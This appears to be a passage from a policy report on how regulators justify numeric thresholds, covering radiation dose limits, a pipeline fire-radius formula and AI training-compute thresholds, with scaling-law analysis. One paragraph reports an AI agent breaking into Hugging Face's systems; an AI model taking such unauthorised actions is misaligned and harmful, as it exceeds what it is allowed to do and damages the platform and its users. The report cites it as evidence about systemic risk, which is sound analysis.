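Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) argues that studies have consistently failed to show significant harm below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly. It notes that people who live with high natural background radiation do not have clearly higher cancer rates. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) also reports the laboratory's arguments that cells repair the damage from low doses and that many of the studies that found harm had serious flaws. The 2015 petitioners went further and told the NRC that low doses are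 beneficial, an idea known as hormesis.

Most of the negative studies are weak evidence against the linear model. As the table shows, even an ideal experiment at 100 mSv needs 100,000 people in each group, so most studies below that dose would find nothing significant even if the model were correct. The petitioners also cited evidence selectively. The National Cancer Institute told the NRC that they had relied on old analyses, and that later follow-ups, often with better dose estimates, no longer supported the earlier findings.

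The laboratory's proposed limits don't follow easily from its evidence either. It would keep the 50 mSv yearly limit for workers and drop any duty to reduce doses below it. A worker at that limit reaches 100 mSv in two years, so the proposal depends on the claim that damage does not accumulate from year to year. INWORKS, however, found that deaths rose with cumulative dose.

The critics' case is stronger at very low doses, because no study can distinguish a straight line to zero from a curve that flattens out below a few millisieverts. The NRC's 2026 proposal cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. The public limit of 1 mSv could therefore still lie in a range where radiation does no harm.

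### The 2025 order and the NRC's response

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider the linear model and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed. The order also targeted ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limit. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said that the model lacked a sound scientific basis. E&E News reported in *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that a draft of the new rule would drop the model.

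The proposal that the NRC published on 15 July 2026 keeps the linear no-threshold model. The agency found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" and concluded that the science does not support a fixed safe dose for cancer. It proposed replacing the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) with specified precautions that facilities would have to take as doses rise towards the limits. The main yearly limits would stay at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, but workers could exceed theirs under multi-year caps, and facilities could apply for higher public limits.

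NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to a rule requiring drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable below the speed limit (Texas Public Radio, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, 2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the agency was keeping the science but discarding the protection based on it.

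The objection has merit, because if every millisievert adds the same risk, a cheap reduction is worth making whether the dose is above or below the limit. The NRC's better argument is that companies often spend much more on reducing doses than the agency's own published figure for what a reduction is worth. But the agency could have told companies to spend no more than that figure, which would have been just as objective and more consistent with the linear model. It decided that clarifying ALARA would not produce a lasting change.

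The expected savings are also modest. In its draft analysis, the NRC estimated them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, although it did not quantify every benefit. Nieh expects the main gains to come from new reactor designs.

Executive Order 14300 required final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated in September, gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the radiation rule. The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026.

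### Who has to prove what

Regulators have to put some number into law even when nobody can test it, so they use a default, which is an assumption that stands until better evidence arrives. Defenders of this practice say a default is acceptable if regulators openly treat it as a policy choice, it errs on the side of safety, and evidence can replace it.

Regulators have been open about the linear model's uncertainty. In its 2021 decision, the NRC said it uses the model only as a basis for regulation, not to assess the actual risk of low doses. It also quoted the International Atomic Energy Agency's description of the model as "not proven--indeed it is probably not provable" at low doses. Setting the dose limits also required a judgement about fairness that no experiment could confirm. In 1991 the NRC set the worker limit so that the risk of fatal cancer would roughly match the risk of death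 in other industries.

It is less certain whether the model errs on the side of safety. It overstates the risk if a threshold exists, but understates it if low doses do more harm per unit than high ones. The steeper INWORKS slope below 100 mSv hints at the second possibility, although the two confidence intervals overlap. Caution about radiation can also cause harm, and the NRC now argues that by holding back nuclear power, excessive caution over tiny doses may do more damage than the doses themselves.

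Replacing the default is harder still, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change. In 1991 the NRC kept the linear model "in the absence of convincing evidence" of a threshold. Critics are unlikely to find that evidence by counting cancers, as Weinberg's mice show. The petitioners filed in February 2015, and the NRC refused in August 2021.

People who wanted stricter limits have also failed to change them. The ICRP recommended lowering the worker limit to an average of 20 mSv a year, but the NRC declined to adopt this in 1991, citing its regulatory experience. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to develop a basis for a lower limit, and in 2016 the agency abandoned the wider revision. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026) still calls the existing limits outdated and seriously non-protective. In practice the burden of proof has favoured the existing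 limits over both looser and stricter ones, rather than favouring safety.

Evidence does sometimes overturn a default assumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally assumes that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, and in 1998 it set its drinking-water goal for chloroform at zero. Yet the agency had already accepted evidence that chloroform causes tumours only at doses high enough to kill cells and trigger regrowth. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down the goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA*, because the law required the agency to use the best available science. The EPA later set a goal of 0.07 milligrams per litre.

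Researchers settled the chloroform case without counting cancers in billions of mice. They could see dead cells in a small number of animals, and because they knew how the tumours arose, they could predict what would happen at lower doses. For radiation, the evidence about mechanism is mostly against a threshold. The EPA told the NRC in 2015 that a single track of radiation through a cell can cause complex DNA damage that the cell often repairs wrongly. Critics reply that cells adapt to low doses and clear away damaged cells nearby. Experiments on these processes are more likely to change the model than another study of workers.

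Researchers would still need to know what result would be enough to change the model. The NRC asked for "convincing evidence" in 1991 and a "regulation-ready" alternative in 2026, but neither phrase describes a finding that researchers could try to obtain. The Basel Committee, by contrast, published in advance the number of bad days that would count against a bank's model. The America First Policy Institute has asked the NRC for a time-bound scientific review comparing the linear model with threshold and hormetic ones. A deadline would help only if the agency also said beforehand which findings would make it change the model.

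## What regulators checked before writing thresholds into law

When US pipeline regulators put the PIR formula into law in December 2003, they had a test of it that its developer had run on twelve accidents. Some of the agency's staff still wanted a larger circle. The lawmakers who chose compute thresholds for AI twenty years later had no comparable test.

### The pipeline formula, 2001 to 2003

The Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), PHMSA's predecessor as pipeline regulator, wanted operators to inspect pipes most carefully where a rupture could hurt the most people, so it had to decide how far a fire could reach. Existing rules required operators to count the buildings within 660 feet of a pipeline. INGAA, the trade association for interstate gas pipelines, said this distance came from photographs of burnt ground, at a time when few pipes were wider than 30 inches or ran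 above 1,000 psi.

Stephens's study, commissioned by the gas industry's research institute, offered a way to calculate the distance for any pipe. In June 2001 the Research and Special Programs Administration asked for comments on whether the model was valid. The agency's subsequent proposal, *Pipeline Safety* (2002), reports written replies from five industry associations, 18 companies and one state agency. The state agency, New York's Department of Public Service, liked the idea of a calculated radius but complained that a heat threshold of 5,000 Btu "conveniently" gave about 660 feet, so most operators would never have to look beyond the strip they already surveyed.

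For a 30-inch pipe at 1,000 psi, the formula gives 655 feet, whereas a threshold of 4,000 Btu would give about 730 feet. The formula's result is close to the older distance of 660 feet, which came from real fires, so the match is mild evidence for the formula. The match also suited the industry that had paid for the study, which was a good reason for an independent check.

RSPA relied mainly on Stephens's own comparison of the model with burnt ground, which it said appeared "to validate the predictive ability of the model". It had also compared the model with its own accident data and concluded that a rupture of most pipelines would not affect anything beyond 660 feet. It did not name those accidents or say how far off the predictions were, so nobody else could repeat the check.

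The agency's account of the evidence contains some slips. It gives 660 feet in one place as the diameter of the burnt zone and in another as the distance from the pipe, which would make the zone twice as wide. It also reports that the model predicted 660 feet for pipes up to 36 inches wide at up to 1,000 psi, but the formula gives about 785 feet for a 36-inch pipe at 1,000 psi.

The 2002 proposal used only two fixed distances, 660 feet and, for large high-pressure pipes, 1,000 feet. *Pipeline Safety* (2003), a second proposal issued that January by the Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), introduced the formula. Operators would calculate the radius of a circle for each pipe, then round it up to a fixed distance such as 300, 660 or 1,000 feet. The rounding added a safety margin, but the industry objected to it, and RSPA's staff looked for another way to add one. In *Pipeline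 Integrity Management*, a set of slides from February, Israni (2003) plotted the radius at 4,000 and 5,000 Btu and with 15% added.

On 27 March, Israni, who managed the programme, told RSPA's advisory committee that staff thought the heat threshold should be 4,000 Btu (minutes in Technical Pipeline Safety Standards Committee, *Executive Summary of Issues*, 2003). At 5,000, a flame could ignite a house within 20 minutes, which staff considered too soon, while at 4,000 it would take about two hours. State regulators strongly preferred the lower figure. Staff also cited a recent rupture on a West Virginia hillside, where the formula predicted a burn of about 580 feet but the fire reached about 700.

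They said that a 15% margin would be enough, but adding 15% to 580 feet gives 667 feet, which would not have covered the accident they had just cited. A threshold of 4,000 Btu would have given about 650 feet.

Others at the meeting defended the plain formula. One committee member said that it had a 95% correlation. The minutes contain no explanation of that figure, and the correlation between calculated and actual burn radius in Stephens's table is 0.83. Andy Drake, of the pipeline operator Duke, acknowledged that two fires had gone slightly beyond the prediction but thought the formula reasonably cautious, and pointed out that a 15% larger radius means over 30% more area. Lois Epstein, of the environmental group Cook Inlet Keeper, concluded from the same two fires, and a third that came close, that the formula needed a margin. Nobody had said beforehand how many such cases would be too many,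 so the same accidents could support either view. Another member, Ted Willke, asked for criteria for the decision and asked what the rule was trying to protect.

Rick Kuprewicz, an independent consultant, said the formula left out the time before the gas ignites and was unsuitable for deciding where to build, but was good enough for choosing where to inspect.

RSPA's Stacey Gerard asked how many more miles of pipe a 15% margin would bring under the rule, but nobody had calculated this. The industry had estimated the effect of a different choice, the minimum number of houses in a circle, which could not be settled by physics. A cut-off of 20 houses would put about 8,500 miles of INGAA members' pipe in HCAs, and the cut-off of 10 that RSPA's staff favoured would put in 15,000.

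In May the committee recommended 20 houses and the radius without a margin, plus a length of pipe equal to the radius at each end of a high consequence area. The Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA) accepted all of this in its final rule, *Pipeline Safety* (2003), published that December. It called the model "sufficiently conservative for use in the screening process", citing the public meetings and written comments. The NTSB had argued for a uniform margin and noted that the 1,000-foot distance would have covered the farthest building burned at Edison. RSPA replied that the long, narrow burns seen in some accidents justified adding length along the pipe instead of width. It did not explain why 5,000 Btu was better than the 4,000 its staff had preferred nine months earlier.

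In December 2002 Congress gave RSPA twelve months to issue the rule, and RSPA published it two days before the deadline. A citizens' advisory committee in Washington State had urged the agency to slow down.

RSPA looked at evidence before it wrote the formula into law, but it never published its own comparison. A committee settled the safety margin by discussion.

### What US law demands

A court would very probably have accepted this record. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to national rules, rejects an agency's model only if the model bears no rational relationship to what it represents.

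*Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994) is one of the rare cases in which a court rejected an agency's use of a model. The EPA had listed MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, as a high-risk air pollutant based on a general model of how pollutants spread from a plant. The court struck down the listing because MDI is solid at room temperature and hardly evaporates, so the model's predictions had little to do with how it behaves. The judges accepted that a model need not fit every case, since its purpose is to simplify, but said they would look harder at an agency that applied a model rigidly after a company had produced detailed evidence of a poor fit.

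The EPA set limits on nitrogen oxide pollution by forecasting how much fuel power plants in each state would burn in 2007, but by 1998 plants in some states were already burning more than that. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), the court allowed the EPA to use its forecasting model but sent the growth figures back, because the agency had not explained why it expected fuel use to fall for a decade while demand for electricity grew. The EPA kept its figures and wrote a fuller explanation, arguing among other things that a state's fuel use can fall as well as rise over several years. The same court accepted this explanation in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2004). An agency must therefore address data that contradict its model, but it may not have to change its figures.

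This standard would prevent a regulator from applying the PIR formula to a crude oil pipeline, but it provides no basis for choosing between 4,000 and 5,000 Btu, because both have a rational relationship to a gas fire.

In December 2004, a year after the pipeline rule, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a bulletin requiring federal agencies to have qualified experts peer-review influential scientific information before releasing it. Stricter rules, including on reviewers' independence, apply to assessments that could have an effect of more than $500 million in any one year, or that are novel or controversial. RSPA expected its pipeline rule to cost $4.7 billion over 20 years, an average of $235 million a year, so its cost alone might not have triggered the stricter rules.

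Reviewers could still have asked about the efficiency factor of 0.35, for which Stephens offered no calculation until 2005. But the bulletin gives agencies wide discretion over the form of most reviews and lets them skip review in some urgent cases, and nobody can sue to enforce it. Reviewers comment on the science and leave policy choices, such as an acceptable chance of death, to the agency. They also rely on existing evidence, so a review would not have produced new measurements of pipeline fires.

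None of these requirements applied to the people who chose the AI thresholds. The bulletin and the rational-relationship test cover federal agencies, not presidents or state legislatures. When someone challenges an ordinary economic law, US courts ask only whether legislators could have had a rational reason for it. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that the reason may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". EU courts also apply a lenient test, asking whether a law is manifestly inappropriate to its aim.

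### The American figure of 10²⁶

| Law | Figure | Status in December 2026 | Who can change it | Can a developer contest it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Commerce Department, while in force | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | In force | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yes |
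| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Legislature | No |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 2027 | Legislature | No |

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. It required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave no reason for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. No publicly known model had used that much compute, so nobody could have compared models above the threshold with models below it. Commerce proposed a reporting rule with the same figure in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order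 on 20 January 2025.

SB 1047, a California bill introduced in February 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As Pistillo and colleagues recount, the final version also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, and it added models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

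Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. They considered compute the most attractive threshold based on a model's cost, but thought that lawmakers should usually combine it with other measures and be able to replace it. They did not test 10²⁶ against a list of models or incidents. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same figure and placed heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

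The evidence for the threshold had hardly changed since the veto of SB 1047, but SB 53 changed what developers must do when a model crosses it. SB 1047 would have required them to include a way to shut a model down and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a 10²⁶ threshold, a $100 million cost test, and a clause covering cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought its definitions close to California's. Similar definitions make compliance simpler for developers, but they aren't evidence that 10²⁶ is the right threshold, and neither legislature published a test of it.

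### The EU's 10²⁵

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no compute threshold, so the impact assessment published with it did not examine one. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes how separate duties for general-purpose models developed over the next two years. EU governments agreed on some obligations in late 2022, the European Parliament proposed its own tiers in June 2023, and negotiators reconciled the two positions that December.

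After the deal, the Commission said that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This fits the law, which defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. But the explanation describes the market in late 2023 and does not show that models become dangerous at about that level. Researchers at CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, questioned whether training compute is a sufficient or even necessary criterion for estimating a model's risk.

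The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, began an internal study of the new chapter only after negotiators had finished, and concluded that it needed more science. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it assembled 15 outside experts, and it then published their six studies (Joint Research Centre, 2025). In one of them, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) called compute the best available proxy before a model's release. They advised using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of ability. They added that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, because the field was changing so fast.

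Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024)). It would do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents EU governments, objects within a few months. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. The threshold would then cover more than the 10 to 20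 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind.

Raising the threshold would reduce the count, but a 2023 model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would then drop out of the category while remaining just as capable. That makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading developers, but a rule meant to control a particular danger, such as help with building a weapon, should cover the model until society has a better defence against that danger.

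The EU can exempt a model that meets the threshold and designate one that falls below it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. Annex XIII of the Act lists other grounds for designating a model, including its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Another of the expert studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. The Annex XIII criteria are the EU's main safeguard against missing risky models below the threshold, but the note that LexisNexis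 described lists further work on systemic-risk criteria among the lower priorities.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

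Just before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the break-in as a real example of the systemic risks the Act was meant to address. Regulators had no field data of this kind in 2023. But one incident cannot show whether the 10²⁵ threshold is well placed, because a threshold ten times higher would probably have covered the same models.

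### Does a provisional trigger need less proof?

Supporters of compute thresholds have a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody tested them. They say the number is only a trigger, and Pistillo and colleagues add that it should come with a way to update it. If lawmakers wait for a validated number, regulators may have no legal way to learn about the most powerful models in the meantime, and may never get the evidence for a better number.

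That argument works well for a duty to notify a regulator or publish a safety plan. It is weaker for the EU's rules, under which a provider above the threshold must also evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks and meet cybersecurity requirements, or face large fines. The EU partly compensates by letting providers contest the presumption. Even a trigger can be expensive, as with the pipeline rule's $4.7 billion.

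The argument also depends on the number being provisional. In 2003 members of the advisory committee described the PIR as a way to decide where inspections should start, and RSPA had promised to review the results and consider extending the requirements to other pipes. The constant of 0.69 is still in the rule, and the regulator has since put it to more uses. Nanney lists about 23,000 miles of "moderate consequence areas", which the rules define using the same radius but with as few as five buildings, or a major road, inside it. PHMSA's accident form still doesn't record how far the damage reached. The figure of 10²⁶ also began as a stopgap, in an executive order, and is now a definition in two state laws.

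Lawmakers can reasonably adopt a threshold on less evidence if they arrange to collect more later. That would mean recording what models above and below the threshold can do and what harm they cause. The current laws gather most of their information from models above it. California's duty to report serious incidents covers only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's covers only models classed as posing systemic risk. Under either law, a dangerous model below the threshold could go unrecorded, which would make the threshold seem to work better than it does.

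California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider the scientific literature and practical matters such as whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered. The law does not require the department to compare the records of models above and below 10²⁶, though it could choose to.

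## Training compute as a measure of AI capability and risk

To compare models on either side of a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how much compute was used to train each model and how dangerous it is. Analysts can estimate training compute for many models, but nobody can measure danger directly, so researchers use scores on capability tests instead. The argument for compute thresholds depends on three claims: more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. There is good evidence for the first claim but little for the last.

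### Estimating training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) explain in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about 4N more.

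Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but well under half of California's. The formula omits attention, the computation that relates tokens to one another, which would add only about 2% to the total for this model.

Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

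Most leading developers no longer publish N or D. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of training compute, listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, but rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision. For several of the others, its researchers used benchmark scores to estimate how much compute a model that good would normally need. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the seven checks they list, the estimate fell on the wrong side of 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵.

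Regulators can ask developers for the real figures but have no independent technical means of checking the answers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

### From compute to prediction error

Prediction error, or loss, measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version of this scaling law:

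L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with Llama 3.1 405B's size and training data, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.82. With ten times the compute, split evenly between more parameters and more tokens, the predicted loss is 1.78. A tenfold increase, which is the gap between the EU threshold (10²⁵) and California's (10²⁶), therefore lowers the predicted loss by only about 2%. The loss also falls smoothly as compute grows, with no kink at either value or elsewhere to suggest where to set a threshold.

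This is the best-supported of the three links, but it still rests on a curve fitted to past training runs. The DeepMind team's largest model, Chinchilla, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so applying the formula to Llama 3.1 405B means extrapolating to about 65 times as much compute. Compute alone also doesn't determine the error. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but performed better, with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the training text.

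The constants in a scaling law also depend on how the model is designed and trained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same error at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A scaling law fitted to LSTMs would have predicted transformer performance badly, with larger errors at larger scales.

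### From prediction error to capability

Forecasters usually convert loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near chance while the loss is high, climb as it falls, and level off near the maximum. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that this often works, but that scores on some tests stop improving while the loss keeps falling, and that larger models do worse than smaller ones on a few tests.

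Averaging over many tests gives a steadier measure of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 (August 2025) a capability of 2.65.

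They fitted the scale without using any information about compute, so comparing the two afterwards is a fair test. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39, just over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That average comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Within individual generations, ten times the compute added between 0.28 and 0.46.

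A single number also leaves out differences between skills that matter for risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a later version of this index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 against Astra's 164. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to know about the skills relevant to those threats, and training compute is even less informative about them than about average capability.

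### How long until a smaller model catches up?

In the capability equation, b rises every year as developers find better algorithms and data. The same amount of compute therefore produces a more capable model each year, and reaching a given capability takes less compute.

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every H months, then after t months it has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/H). A model that uses a tenth of the compute matches today's model when that factor reaches 10:

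t = H × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 × H

With H at 8 months, this takes a little over two years.

Estimates of H vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several older figures, including a halving time of 8 months from Epoch AI and a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho put the rate at around tenfold, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that favours strict limits on AI, published the fastest estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which gives 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on how the analyst averages the results.

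| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time (months) | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's older figure | 2.8-fold | 8 | 27 |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 6 | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | 3.6 | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57-fold | 2.1 | 7 |

The wait can be twice as long if "a tenth the size" means a tenth of the parameters rather than a tenth of the compute. Developers who follow the Chinchilla recipe reduce the training text in proportion to the parameters, so the smaller model takes a hundredth of the compute.

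Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The older figures cover only the main training run and are meant to isolate the effect of better methods. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, which is how soon after someone reaches a capability anyone can reach it with less compute, by any means, including learning from the first model's outputs. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a legal threshold because a capable model below the threshold is a missed case however its developer built it.

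MIRI's method probably overstates how fast the training compute needed for a given capability is falling. It follows the model that used the least compute at each capability level, so underestimating a model's compute lowers the trend. Newer developers may also have trained for the benchmarks. Estimates for separate capability levels range from a twofold yearly fall to a 30,000-fold one. A critic replying to the post thought this range suggested the method was unreliable, but still expected about a 13-fold fall over the following year.

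Individual models suggest that the faster rates are at least possible. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later. The newer model took a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests. Both models come from one developer and were picked because they were unusually efficient for their time, so the comparison doesn't show how fast progress usually is.

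Researchers also disagree about why the compute requirement falls, which affects how long a threshold lasts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe, both of which help more at larger scales. If that pattern holds, small developers gain less from new methods than the averages suggest, and thresholds become outdated more slowly. However, the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸, and even 10²³ is only a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Ho's newsletter gives more weight to better training data, partly because models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

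### Reinforcement learning, distillation and thinking time

Scaling laws describe the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. Three other ways of improving a model have become more important, and each weakens the link between training compute and capability.

After the main run, developers train a model further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers or completed tasks. In 2024 Heim and Koessler reported that such improvements could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They still advised regulators not to count this stage, since it usually used about 1% of the main run's compute, and 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. That advice is now outdated, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, depend on reinforcement learning. Some developers now use a lot of compute for it,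 and MIRI gives xAI's Grok 4 as an example. Ho's newsletter points out that developers publish too little about this compute, so nobody outside the companies can tell how fast it is growing.

Ranking models by training compute can place a less capable model above a more capable one. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is ahead by 0.56, or about a year of progress at the frontier.

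Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the training compute. The AI Act partly covers this in a recital that includes compute spent on generating synthetic data in the count, so some of the larger model's compute may count towards the smaller one's total. But a developer who distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute went into it.

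Finally, the same trained model can do better if it spends more compute on each answer. With identical training compute, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with extended reasoning and 41 without it on the ten-benchmark index that MIRI used. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that the EU threshold and the revoked US one ignore this compute, and suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Ansari offers these figures as an illustration, not a measurement.

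A developer pays for training once, but running a model for longer costs money every time. In MIRI's comparison, the smaller Qwen model cost more to use than the larger one because it wrote much more before answering. The expense adds up over millions of answers, but it may not matter to someone who needs a single working cyberattack. In one study that MIRI cites, a successful exploit cost about $24.

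### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, because a FLOP count doesn't measure people's intentions or society's defences.

There is little field data on this link. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults in June and September 2026 whether they had experienced cyber incidents, and detected no increase since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but the polls were only three months apart and would miss attacks on companies or governments. They also measured the combined effect of the model, its safeguards and everyone's defences. A threshold ought to cover a capable model even if its developer prevents harm by blocking misuse.

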